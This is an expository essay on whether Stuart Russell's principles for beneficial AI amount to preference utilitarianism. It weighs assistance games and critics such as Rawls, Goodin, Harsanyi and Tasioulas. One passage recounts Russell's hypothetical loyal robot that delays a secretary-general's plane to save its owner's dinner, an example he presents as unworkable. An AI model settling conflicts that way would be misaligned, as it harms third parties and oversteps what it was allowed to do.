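# Whether Maximizing Human Preferences in AI Amounts to Preference Utilitarianism

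## Russell's three principles and what preference utilitarianism is

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed three principles for designing AI systems that stay beneficial to people however capable they become. The central principle is that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences. This sounds much like preference utilitarianism, a theory moral philosophers have long debated, which holds that the right act is the one that maximizes the sum of satisfied preferences, counting each person equally. Readers disagree about whether Russell has built this contested moral theory into the foundations of AI or merely uses similar vocabulary.

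Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write an objective into a machine and the machine finds the best means to it. People hardly ever manage to write down everything they care about. His later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, gives the example of social media algorithms that aim at clicks and learn to manipulate their users into clicking more predictably. He told Quanta Magazine for a 2020 article that his alternative came to him on the Paris metro in 2014. The idea was that what mattered, and so the purpose of AI, was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". The principles he published in 2019 use neither "aggregate" nor "experience", and much of the dispute is about whether they still involve an aggregate without saying so.

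### The principles and what Russell means by a preference

The principles appear on page 173 of *Human Compatible*. The first is in Russell's words, the others in paraphrase:

1. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences."
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is its ultimate evidence about what they prefer.

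Russell wrote the three principles to guide AI researchers and developers in thinking about design, not as explicit laws for AI systems to follow (p. 172). In an endnote, he says the parallel with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics is a coincidence. He also treats maximizing as a way to describe a rational agent from the outside, since the agent may choose well without calculating anything (p. 25). A machine could therefore satisfy the principles without any code that states them.

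The word "only" rules out a machine that values its own survival for its own sake, which is the consequence Russell stresses. It also seems to rule out a machine that gives animals, promises or fairness any weight beyond what people's preferences give them. Russell openly accepts this for animals, arguing on pages 174 and 175 that human preferences already include concern for animals, and that a machine that cared about animals more than people do would be hard to defend.

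Russell uses "preference" in a much wider sense than taste. On page 26 and again on page 173, he asks the reader to imagine watching two movies, each showing a future life the viewer might lead in enough detail to be a virtual experience of it. The viewer could then say which life is preferable, or that neither is. A preference is a ranking of this kind. The movies show only the viewer's own possible lives, but Russell must mean preferences to cover more than that, because he lets them range over the lives of others on page 24 and calls them all-encompassing on page 173. They can also concern how a result comes about. Someone may want to reach a goal unaided and prefer failure to success with a machine's help. Russell writes in a note on page 314 that the machine should normally not help in that case.

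He concedes that real people are less orderly than this. Suppose someone prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. Whichever pizza they get, they would prefer another. A machine can satisfy only the consistent part of their preferences, such as preferring any pizza to none. Russell also notes that the movie test may be stricter than safety requires, because to avoid catastrophe it is enough that adults can recognize a catastrophic future when it is spelled out.

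### From rankings to numbers, and from behavior to preferences

A machine needs a numerical measure of whatever it is meant to maximize. Economists and AI researchers use utility, a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. Utility is neither money nor pleasure. Most people would take a certain $10 million over a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100, although the gamble pays a dollar more on average. The eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained such choices by proposing that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, that person chooses as if maximizing expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theorem deals with one person at a time and gives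 no way to compare one person's utility with another's.

Assistance games are the mathematical form of the three principles. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, defines such a game for two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and a parameter that stands for what the human wants. The human knows the parameter, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it watches the human act. The robot learns what the human wants without adopting those wants as its own. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to help make it, rather than to want coffee itself.

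Russell's paperclip game, on pages 194 to 196, illustrates this updating. Harriet, the human, can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie, the robot, watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. One paperclip plus one staple is always worth a dollar to Harriet, but Robbie does not know how the dollar divides. Suppose she values paperclips at 45 cents and staples at 55. On her own, she would make two staples, but with Robbie watching, she does better to make one of each. After seeing that choice, he makes 50 of each, for a total of 51 pairs worth $51. If she made two staples, he would make 90 more, for a total of 92 staples worth $50.60. Robbie never learns her exact values, but he learns enough to do what he would have done if he had known them.

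Uncertainty also gives a machine a reason to defer. In the example on page 198, Robbie is deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel, which is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to +60. Booking at once has an expected value of +10, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If Robbie first explains the plan and lets her stop him, there is a 40 percent chance that she stops him, which has a value of 0, and a 60 percent chance that she lets him proceed, which has an average value of +30. Waiting has an expected value of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Robbie waits.

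These cases are tiny, and for years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, trained an assistant to help a player in the building game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player had in mind. After watching the player outline a foundation, the assistant dug it out. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. In tests with a simulated player and houses new to the assistant, it built 27 percent of the structure and reduced the player's building actions from about 200 to 158. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extended the theory to repeated encounters between an informed human and an uninformed assistant.

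All of these results concern a machine serving one person. They are good evidence that a machine can learn what someone wants by watching, but not about what it should do when two people want incompatible things. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different limit. The machine in an assistance game is unsure which utility function a person has, but it assumes that a utility function is the right way to represent what the person values. This criticism seems correct about the games, though it has less force against the three principles, which mention preferences but not utility functions.

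### The moral theories in dispute

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their outcomes. If breaking a promise would do slightly more good than harm, even counting the disappointment and loss of trust, a consequentialist concludes that one should break it. Deontology is the view that morality depends at least partly on duties and rules that do not derive from outcomes. Many deontologists believe in side constraints, which are limits on how one may treat people that hold even when breaking them would bring a better outcome. On this view, one may still have to keep the promise. Contractualism is the view that acts are right when they accord with principles that one can justify to each person affected. A contractualist therefore asks whether the person who received the promise could fairly object to a principle that allows breaking promises in such cases.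 Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what an honest or just person would do.

On page 217, Russell lists consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, but not contractualism, as the principal approaches to ethics. He favors consequentialism as the most relevant to designing machines.

Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism. Its classical version takes pleasure to be the only good and pain the only bad, whereas preference utilitarianism values the satisfaction of preferences instead. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine, which gives its users the illusion of friends and achievements, illustrates the difference. If pleasure were all that mattered, everyone would have reason to plug in. But the machine does not satisfy a person's preference for real friends, however pleasant the illusion.

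The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classical utilitarianism into eleven claims and points out that most pairs of them are logically independent, so that a philosopher can keep some and drop others. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, gets by with four elements common to all utilitarian theories. Preference utilitarianism comes apart in the same way, into five commitments:

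1. Only outcomes matter. A promise or a past injustice bears on what to do next only through its effects.
2. Outcomes matter only through satisfied preferences. Classical utilitarians count pleasure and pain instead, and the philosopher G. E. Moore also counted beauty and truth.
3. Preferences add up. Enough small gains can outweigh one very large loss, so there is some number of mild headaches whose prevention would be better than saving a life. Some people who judge acts by outcomes balk at this.
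4. Everyone counts equally. Preferences of equal strength get equal weight, whoever holds them. Prioritarians disagree and give extra weight to the worst off, and so does anyone who thinks parents may put their own children first.
5. This is the whole criterion of right action. Nothing else makes an act right or wrong.

The theory amounts to choosing the act that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities, which for two people is U₁ + U₂. Adding different people's utilities requires a common scale, and philosophers still disagree about how to construct one.

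Preference utilitarianism gives a complete criterion for what makes an act right, which is different from a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to choose its acts. Almost all utilitarians advise against using their theory as a decision procedure. The textbook chapter borrows a comparison with golf from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in which physics determines where the ball will land, but good players line up their shots without working out any equations. So designers could build a machine that runs on simple rules, such as never lying, and still be preference utilitarians if they chose the rules because of the total satisfaction the rules produce. Conversely, a designer may want a household robot to serve people's preferences without holding any view about what makes human acts right, much as a hospital may tell its staff to put patients' wishes first without taking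 a side in moral philosophy.

### Three answers

Russell's first principle seems to match these commitments only partly. It directs the machine toward outcomes and measures them by preferences, but it includes nothing about adding up people's preferences or weighting them equally. Whether it implies anything about right action in general depends on how much one reads into advice for engineers.

On one reading, the principles are neutral between moral theories. People's moral convictions are among the things they care about, so the machine learns a deontologist's preferences along with a utilitarian's and adds no convictions of its own. Russell says that he does not want to install any single value system. On another reading, the principles are preference utilitarianism, the theory of R. M. Hare, Peter Singer and John Harsanyi, because a machine that maximizes satisfied preferences and gives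 independent weight to nothing else does exactly what that theory recommends.

The remaining view is that the principles are incomplete, because people rank outcomes differently and the principles do not specify how to combine their preferences. Suppose plan A gives Alice a utility of 10 and Bob a utility of 1, while plan B gives each of them 5. Adding the utilities favors plan A, 11 to 10. Multiplying them favors plan B, 25 to 10, and so does comparing only the worse-off person under each plan, 5 to 1. Each of these is an aggregation rule, a way of turning many people's preferences into one ranking. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later essay by Russell, gives this view some support, since it lists among the open research problems how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person.

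Some of the answers are compatible. For example, someone could hold that the three principles are incomplete as written but become preference utilitarianism once one adds what Russell says elsewhere in the book about how to complete them.

People with opposed moral views could accept the same machines without first settling their differences if Russell's principles are neutral. But if the principles are preference utilitarianism, machines built on them would follow one disputed theory even when serving people who reject it. This matters more if the principles become official standards, and Russell hopes for something similar. He wants a technical consensus on design templates that would give policy makers concrete guidance for regulation.

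If the principles are incomplete, whoever selects the aggregation rule makes the moral choice, and whether there should be such a rule at all becomes an open question. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish satisfying one person's preferences from satisfying the aggregate preferences of many people, and they reject both as general aims for AI. They propose that each system follow standards suited to its social role, which its stakeholders negotiate and agree on. Their criticism applies well beyond Russell, because they find that most current approaches to aligning AI with human values, including the common practice of training models on human ratings, rest on similar assumptions about preferences.

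## The case that the principles take no side between moral theories

When Russell spoke about aligning machines with human values, people asked him whose values he meant and who would decide. The sharpest version of the complaint was that white male Western scientists were presuming to encode everyone's values. In an endnote in *Human Compatible*, Russell traces it to a 2016 Slate article by Adam Elkus, who he thinks misread a brief interview. Russell writes on page 177 that the first and most common misunderstanding of his proposal is that he wants to install a value system of his own design. His reply contains several arguments, which do not all support the same conclusion.

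### No designer's values

Part of the reply is that Russell uses "value" only in a technical sense, as he says on page 178 of *Human Compatible*. In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas, but economists and AI researchers use the word for something close to utility, which applies to anything "from pizza to paradise". Russell wants machines to give him the right pizza and not to destroy the human race by accident. He used "preferences" in the principles because he thought the word carried fewer preconceptions about morality.

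He also thinks that designers should not install values even if everyone trusted them to choose well, since they would probably get some detail wrong and the mistake could be catastrophic. This is a good reason to keep moral theories, including correct ones, out of the code. But it is a point about safety, and a convinced utilitarian could accept it and build a machine that learns what people want because learning will satisfy more preferences than guessing.

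The machine Russell describes learns to predict which life each person would prefer, rather than looking for one ideal set of preferences. In principle it could hold a separate model for each of the billions of people on Earth, and Russell points out that Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. A monk and a stock trader would each have their own model, and neither would have to justify their way of life to the engineers who build the machine.

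The machine would also not pick up the vices of the people it studies. Russell's example on page 179 of *Human Compatible* is an official who takes bribes for building permits because his salary will not pay for his children's university education. The machine learns that he badly wants his children to do well, and it looks for ways to help him that do not reduce anyone else's well-being. The example is persuasive, but the requirement to protect other people's well-being comes from a decision about how far the machine may go for one person at the expense of others, not from its model of the official, who may care nothing for the people he extorts.

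Russell does not want to lock in one generation's preferences either. If people come to care more about animals, he expects machines to adapt. In a note on page 320, he considers whether the people of 2019 might build machines that hold the people of 2099 to the preferences of 2019. He compares this to a constitution that allows no amendments, and thinks the later generation should be free to override the earlier one after suitable deliberation, since it has to live with the consequences. Adapting to such changes would be much harder for a machine with a moral theory built into it.

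### Moral convictions as preferences

Russell's most direct claim about moral theories is in note 28 on page 319 of *Human Compatible*. The note accompanies a simple model of two people, Alice and Bob, in which Alice's utility is her own well-being plus some fraction of Bob's, depending on how much she cares about him. Russell says that much more general models are possible. Some people might want to avoid severe inequality even if that lowers the total, and others might wish that nobody had preferences about inequality. He writes that the approach therefore "accommodates multiple moral theories held by individuals" without insisting that any of them is correct or should have much sway over people who hold a different one. He credits the philosopher Toby Ord with pointing this out.

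This is the strongest argument for neutrality, because designers would not have to decide whether inequality is bad. They would only have to build a machine that detects who thinks so, and how strongly. A moral conviction may not remain the same thing once a machine counts it as a preference. Even if it does, the passage to which the note belongs presents a difficulty, because in it the robot, Robbie, maximizes the sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities. The note allows almost anything to go into each person's utility, but Robbie still maximizes the sum.

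Suppose one plan gives Alice a well-being of 3 and Bob 9, while another gives each of them 5. If neither cares about inequality, the unequal plan has the higher total utility, 12 to 10. But suppose Alice is an egalitarian whose utility falls by half a point for every point of difference between her and Bob. The unequal plan is then worth 3 − 3 = 0 to her, and the equal plan has the higher total, 10 to 9. If her utility falls by only a quarter of a point, the unequal plan is worth 1.5 to her and again has the higher total, 10.5 to 10.

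The machine counted Alice's moral theory in both cases without judging whether it is true. But Alice does not believe that equality matters in proportion to how strongly she feels about it. A machine that considered only the worse-off person would have chosen the equal plan every time, even if Alice had no opinion about equality. The choice depended on the strength of her feeling and the rule for combining utilities, and her theory did not affect the rule.

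According to *Human Welfare*, a review of *Utilitarianism and Beyond* in the London Review of Books, Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams, who edited the collection, call this treatment of moral convictions "reduction" and consider it characteristic of utilitarianism. Reduction puts interests, ideals, aspirations and desires on the same level and represents them all as preferences. So Russell and Ord offer as evidence of neutrality a feature that these two critics regard as a mark of the theory Russell is supposed to be neutral about.

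### Catastrophes and dilemmas

Russell also denies that he wants to equip machines with ethics so that they can resolve moral dilemmas. People often bring up trolley problems, in which someone must choose whether to kill one person to save others, because these seem relevant to self-driving cars. On page 178 of *Human Compatible*, he answers that such cases are dilemmas only because there are good arguments for either choice. He does not think the question of whether humanity should survive is a dilemma of this kind. He adds that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas the wrong way, "whatever that is", without great harm to humanity.

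Nearly every moral theory favors human survival, so a machine that did nothing except avoid catastrophe would be almost neutral between them. In a note on page 315, Russell mentions one exception, the anti-natalists, who believe that having children is wrong because to live is to suffer and because people do so much damage to the Earth. He writes that if anyone considers the existence of humanity a dilemma, he supposes he does want machines to resolve that one the right way, and few readers will object.

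A bigger problem is that the first principle requires much more than avoiding catastrophe. A machine that maximizes the realization of preferences has to choose among many acceptable futures, and moral theories differ on which of those is best. Some of these differences have enormous stakes. Russell worries on page 225 that machines may have to evaluate policies that change the size of the human population, when philosophers have not settled whether a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and happier one. On the next page, he says that people need to work out which moral theory avoids unacceptable consequences before they entrust such decisions to machines. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that machines can get most dilemmas wrong without much harm, unless he means only dilemmas as small in scale as the trolley problem.

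### Chinese and American values

Russell restated his position in a reply to Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema Magazine. Gardels had written that people do not all agree on one conception of the good life, so aligning AI with "universal values" must mean recognizing many belief systems. As Gardels reports in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell answered that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal set of values to put into the machine. He did not object to recognizing many belief systems and thought it far from impossible. His example was "a simple utilitarian AI" that maximizes the sum of utilities for all of humanity. Its choice will reflect the supposed communitarian values of Chinese people when its action affects only them, and the supposed individualism of Americans when it affects only Americans.

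Humanity's total utility is the total for Chinese people plus the total for everyone else. If an action leaves everyone else's utility unchanged, maximizing the total for Chinese people also maximizes humanity's total. The machine doesn't have to be given a position on communitarianism or a border between the two groups. This answers Gardels's fear that alignment would flatten the world's differences.

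But this works only if outsiders do not care what happens to Chinese people. Preferences in Russell's wide sense include external preferences, or preferences about what happens to other people. An American who cares about religious freedom in China has one, and so does a Chinese critic of American gun laws. A machine that adds up everybody's preferences has to count these too, so few actions affect the preferences of only one group.

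Russell told Gardels that actions that do affect both groups will require trade-offs, whether an AI system, the United Nations, Microsoft or God makes the choice. That seems right, but it doesn't show that every way of making those trade-offs is equally acceptable to people with different moral views, and in his own example Russell makes them the utilitarian way.

Russell went on to consider a deeply held religious belief that requires killing you for no other good reason. He said people would by and large agree that your right to life prevails every time, which puts an upper bound on the weight such beliefs can have. But limiting the weight of each believer's wish would not protect you every time. If your life weighs a million times as much as one believer's wish, a million and one believers outweigh it. The machine would have to limit the believers' combined weight or leave the wish out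 altogether. Either would be a sensible precaution, but it would come from Russell's own widely shared moral judgment, not from a simple sum of preferences or the models of the people involved.

### Neutral about what?

Neutrality can mean two things in this debate. A machine is neutral about the good life if it ranks ways of living only by how the people concerned rank them. It is neutral about conflicts if it settles them without relying on a moral position that some of those people could reasonably reject.

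Russell makes a good case for neutrality about what makes a good life. A machine with a separate model of each person, built by designers who install no ideals of their own, can serve a monk and a stock trader equally well as long as neither interferes with the other. Russell says machines may need to make exceptions, for example for people who actively want others to suffer. But his case largely answers the complaint about Western scientists imposing their values.

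Even with an accurate model of what each person wants and how badly, the machine still has to decide who gives way when their preferences conflict. In the earlier example of plans A and B, adding and multiplying favored different plans although both rules used the same information about Alice and Bob, so better models would not have settled the choice.

Serving only the machine's owner would not avoid the problem. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a loyal robot that rescues its owner's anniversary dinner by delaying a secretary-general's plane (p. 215). The robot has settled a conflict in its owner's favor. Russell finds such loyalty unworkable unless the robot also considers other people's preferences. He suggests treating everyone equally for the time being (p. 174). Most people would find that more attractive than loyalty to the owner, but it is a moral position too. It also does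 not specify a rule, because adding utilities with equal weights and giving everyone an equal share both treat people equally.

Russell's later statements also leave conflicts unresolved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the preferences of evil people and the comparison of different people's preferences among the issues still to be worked out. In a February 2025 talk in Oxford, summarized in Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell complained that many AI researchers make utilitarian assumptions without saying so. He asked whether a system should attend to the preferences of its designer, its user, everybody, or some weighted combination, and how much weight future generations should get. He also asked whether AI systems should respect preferences that other people have manipulated for their own benefit. That last question bears on what makes a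 life good, because a machine that disregards manipulated preferences needs some standard for telling them from genuine ones.

### Whether preference satisfaction is a neutral currency

So far, the discussion has assumed that measuring everyone's good by preferences is neutral. Two essays in *Utilitarianism and Beyond* deny this. In *The diversity of goods*, the philosopher Charles Taylor observes that people regard some ways of living as higher than others, and that a higher goal need not be the one they feel most strongly about. His example is self-government. Citizens of modern republics value deciding their own fate through common deliberation, and consider it a higher form of life than living under even an enlightened despot. They may go on valuing it when it means somewhat less general welfare. Taylor concludes that no procedure that relies on a single consideration, including theories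 based on an ideal contract, can do justice to all the goods that people recognize.

Russell has a partial answer. Someone comparing the two movies of possible future lives can prefer the one with self-government because they consider it a higher form of life, and the machine will record that preference. But when the machine weighs that preference against somebody else's wish for cheaper electricity, it compares only how strongly each person prefers something, and so loses the distinction Taylor cares about.

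In the other essay, *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, John Rawls (1982) begins by dividing theories of justice into two kinds. Some recognize a single rational good for everybody, as Plato and Aquinas did, while liberal theories accept that reasonable people pursue many different goods with no common measure. Rawls thinks utilitarians belong with the first kind, although they seem liberal because they let people want whatever they like (p. 160). In his view, they also believe in one rational good, the satisfaction of desires or preferences.

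Rawls's argument depends on what a society would need in order to compare its members' satisfaction. Suppose a person's well-being is w = u(x, y), where x lists the person's circumstances, such as goods, rights and opportunities, and y lists features of the person, including abilities, desires and ultimate aims. If u is to serve as a public standard, everyone has to accept the same function. Everyone then agrees, for any two people, whose overall situation is better, with their aims and characters taken into account. If Alice scores higher than Bob, Bob would rather be Alice, complete with her aims and character. He also has reason to give up his own aims whenever different ones would score better. Rawls calls people who think like this "bare persons" (pp. 180–181), because they would abandon any attachment or loyalty for a life with more satisfaction. He borrowed his formulation of the standard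 from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was himself uneasy that such comparisons deny people's individuality.

Actual people are committed to particular ways of life. Rawls imagines a society in which one group values contemplation, gentleness and the care of nature, while another values self-discipline, risk and competition. Each group dislikes the other's way of life, and no scale of satisfaction is acceptable to both. He thinks they can still agree on what he calls primary goods, which people need whatever their aims: basic liberties, free choice of occupation, access to positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. For Rawls, justice concerns people's shares of these goods, not how satisfied they are.

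If one person is content with milk, bread and beans and another is distraught without expensive wines, Rawls does not think justice entitles the second person to anything extra, because he regards adults as responsible for their tastes (pp. 168–169). More importantly, he does not accept the strength of a desire as a reason in matters of justice. His example is religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly people oppose the religion of others (p. 171). Russell, in his reply to Gardels, gave deeply held religious belief a limited weight. If a large majority intensely wants to suppress a small sect, a machine that maximizes satisfied preferences has to count that wish, unless someone has told it not to. A government that followed Rawls would ignore the wish, so the machine is not neutral between these two views of justice.

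The argument about bare persons has less force against Russell. It depends on citizens judging their own lives by the common scale, but a machine could compare their utilities from the outside while they kept all their commitments. Russell expects rough comparisons of this kind to be possible. But people who lose a conflict will want a reason, and being told that other people's preferences were stronger or more numerous will satisfy only those who already think strength and number should decide. Rawls's primary goods are not neutral ground either, because his principles rule out any way of life that requires oppressing others.

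### Impartial officials

Someone has to settle conflicts, and a defender of Russell could say that counting everyone's preferences equally is at least impartial. The philosopher Robert Goodin offers the best support for this reply. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), he concedes that utilitarianism looks unattractive as a personal code, partly because it has no obvious place for a person's attachments and loyalties, but he argues that the same impersonality is a virtue in a public official. In his view, officials should serve the public at large and play no favorites. Complete neutrality may be impossible, but they should strive for it (p. 9). In a later article, *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (1998), he extends this argument to ordinary people when they act as citizens and voters.

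A machine whose actions affect many people is more like an official than a friend. Russell notes on page 214 of *Human Compatible* that humans have rights that can conflict with a duty to act for others, and that machines do not. Nobody expects a typical person to die to save strangers, but people will expect it of robots. The common objection that utilitarianism demands too much of its followers therefore has little force when applied to machines.

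Still, being impartial between people does not make an official neutral between moral theories. An official who followed Rawls would also be impartial, as would one who settled conflicts by lottery. Goodin does not claim to be neutral between theories, and he openly defends utilitarianism as the right one for public life.

Goodin also rejects the version of utilitarianism that counts preferences. He wants officials to promote people's welfare, by which he means the resources and basic capabilities that are useful to them whatever they ultimately want (pp. 13–14). One reason is that preferences vary so much that officials would be overwhelmed, whereas basic interests are fairly standard. A machine with a model of every person might cope, so this reason is weaker for AI than it was for civil servants in 1995. His other reason is that people sometimes fail to recognize what would satisfy them,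 and better models of their present preferences would not change that. Although Goodin is a utilitarian, his measure is close to the primary goods of Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism. Both looked for a standard that officials could use in public, and both chose something other than preferences.

Goodin's defense relies on the limits of government in another way. Critics say that utilitarians would hang an innocent person to calm a mob if doing so increased total utility. Goodin replies that officials cannot tailor their choices to each case. They have to adopt lasting policies for standard situations, and those policies become public knowledge. If a government were known to hang innocent people, everyone would worry about being next, and the anxiety would outweigh the gain (pp. 22–23). Machines that model each person in detail could tailor their choices far more finely than officials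 can. They would protect innocent people in the same way only if they also had to follow public rules.

Finally, Goodin admits that comparisons of different people's utilities will always be rough, so utilitarian advice on policy will often be indeterminate. He welcomes this because it leaves room for politics, and he would distrust a political theory that left none (p. 21). A designer who accepted this would leave many close conflicts to public debate rather than let the machine resolve them all by formula. But Goodin expects utilitarianism to set the terms of that debate, and people who reject the theory would want to argue about the terms too.

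## The case that the principles are preference utilitarianism

Russell comes close to presenting his principles as preference utilitarianism. On page 220 of *Human Compatible*, he describes the preference utilitarianism of the economist John Harsanyi as "roughly consistent with the first principle of beneficial AI". How much Russell concedes here depends on what Harsanyi and the theory's other main defenders, the philosophers R. M. Hare and Peter Singer, held. Their versions differ in ways that matter for the comparison.

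### Hare, Singer and Harsanyi

Hare tried to derive utilitarianism from the logic of moral language. His fullest statement of the argument is the book *Moral Thinking* (1981), and a shorter version is the essay *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and Beyond* (1982). In Hare's view, anyone who makes a moral judgment prescribes the same thing for every situation exactly like the present one, no matter who is in which position. A landlord who says he ought to evict a tenant must be willing to prescribe his own eviction if he were in the tenant's place and had the tenant's wishes instead of his own.

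When an act affects several people, Hare imagines occupying each of their positions in random order, and gives each the same weight as his own (pp. 25–26). He concludes that he should choose whatever benefits them most in total. He counts the desires people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused, rather than whatever they happen to want (p. 28).

Hare regards an ideal as a kind of desire, and when he makes a moral decision he counts his own moral ideals only as those of one affected person among others (p. 29). He called the result a form of utilitarianism. Russell's machine treats an egalitarian's convictions in much the same way.

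Hare did not want people to reason this way all the time. He distinguished everyday moral thinking, done under pressure, from what he later called critical thinking, which takes unlimited time and full knowledge of the facts. Everyday thinking relies on general principles, such as keeping promises, that people have learned so thoroughly that they feel repugnance at breaking them. People need such principles because they are short of time and information and easily deceive themselves in their own favor. Hare imagines an archangel who can do critical thinking perfectly and has ordinary children to raise. The archangel would use critical thinking to select good general principles and implant those in the children, rather than teach them to calculate on every occasion (p. 32). Hare thus separates the criterion of right action from the procedure for deciding what to do.

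Singer (2011) acknowledges in *Practical Ethics* that Hare, his teacher at Oxford, influenced the book's ethical foundations (p. xii). Singer begins with the idea that an ethical judgment has to go beyond the judge's own point of view, so my interests do not count for more just because they are mine. *Chapter 33 Chapter Summary*, an Oxford University Press study aid on his essay about animals, gives the principle he draws from this: similar interests deserve equal weight whatever the race, gender or species of the being that has them, and any being that can suffer has interests. If we understand interests as preferences, the result is a preference utilitarianism that includes animals.

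In the preface to the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer writes that he can no longer confidently maintain that his earlier position, "based solely on preference utilitarianism", satisfactorily answers two questions: whether creating a new being can make up for killing a similar one, and whether a larger number of beings who enjoy their lives would make the world better (p. x). He had also become more open to the idea of ethical truths that do not depend on what anyone desires (p. xiii). In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which he wrote with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he defended hedonistic utilitarianism, which values pleasure rather than satisfied preferences. Even utilitarians, then, dispute a principle that counts only preferences. Singer's two questions about population are among those that Russell says people must settle before machines act on the answers.

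Harsanyi's version is the closest to Russell's. His 1977 essay *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, which Sen and Williams also reprinted, asks what distinguishes a moral judgment from a selfish one. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich is expressing a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he would have to choose between capitalism and socialism as if he had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. In a society of n people, each position then has a probability of 1/n, and a rational person chooses the system with the highest expected utility:

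W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

This is the average utility of everyone in the society. In the earlier example, plan A gives Alice and Bob utilities of 10 and 1, and plan B gives them 5 each. Someone with an even chance of being either person would choose plan A, because its expected utility is 5.5 and plan B's is 5. Hare preferred the total to the average, but the same acts maximize both unless an act changes the number of people.

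Harsanyi also proved a theorem that leads to a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being, a step they think John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Hare took for granted.

The utilities in Harsanyi's formula represent preferences because he believed in preference autonomy, the principle that only a person's own preferences determine what is good for that person. People do not always choose what is good for them, so he distinguished the preferences they show in their behavior from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind (p. 55 of the essay). Harsanyi's later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* gives the example of Ron,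 who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. Ron would ask for A if he knew the medical facts, so his preference for A is the one that counts. A drug addict who decides after careful reflection that he should quit has an informed preference for quitting, even if he seldom resists the urge. But if he decides after equally careful reflection that he is better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that as well.

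Russell's machine must also allow for the fact that people are imperfectly rational and so don't always act on their preferences (*Human Compatible*, p. 177). Like Harsanyi, Russell lets the observer correct a person's mistakes about how to get what they want, but not replace what they want with something the observer considers better.

### Tasioulas's charge

John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford and the first director of its Institute for Ethics in AI, writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that Russell appears to take it as an axiom that the right thing to do is whatever maximizes the fulfilment of human preferences (p. 235). On this reading, people do well to the extent that they get what they prefer, morality requires maximizing the fulfilment of preferences, and ethics consists of predicting which act or policy will achieve that.

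Tasioulas considers the objections to this view fatal. He asks why a few Christians should not be fed to the lions if enough Romans are eager to watch. He adds that preferences may come from prejudice, false information or adaptation to oppression. He knows that some philosophers defend versions of preference utilitarianism designed to meet these difficulties. Harsanyi's version, for example, deals with false information by counting people's true preferences, and it excludes malicious ones. But Tasioulas complains that Russell barely acknowledges in his book how contestable the theory is.

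He also thinks the theory appeals to AI researchers because they work with data and formal methods and see rationality as optimization, and the theory makes ethics an optimization problem. He compares them to the cobblers and shipbuilders of Plato's day, who thought their technical skill qualified them to judge much else. He may well be right about why the theory is popular in the field, but that isn't evidence that the theory is false.

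*Human Compatible* has several pages on challenges to utilitarianism, so the complaint that Russell ignores the controversy is unfair as it stands. He introduces utilitarianism as one proposal among many, and as the most susceptible to loopholes because it is the most clearly specified (p. 221). For instance, he cites the philosopher Karl Popper's proposal to minimize human suffering, and R. N. Smart's reply that the best way to do this would be to make humanity extinct.

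Still, the challenges Russell takes most seriously give Tasioulas some support. Russell says the two most important debates for designing machines that serve many people are about how to compare different people's utilities and how to compare populations of different sizes (p. 222). Both debates are about how to calculate a total, not whether a machine should maximize one. He attributes the worry that utilitarianism is incompatible with individual rights to a misunderstanding (p. 219). So he knows that utilitarianism has unsolved problems, but he treats them mostly as problems for utilitarians to solve.

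It is harder to say whether Russell holds the theory that Tasioulas attributes to him. The 2022 article qualifies the attribution with "appears", but Tasioulas's later essay, *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, does not. He writes there that, according to Russell, the right thing to do is whatever maximizes the fulfilment of preferences, which reduces ethics to "a technical exercise in prediction and optimisation". Russell makes no such general statement where he introduces the principles or where he argues for consequentialism. In both places he is discussing what machines should do.

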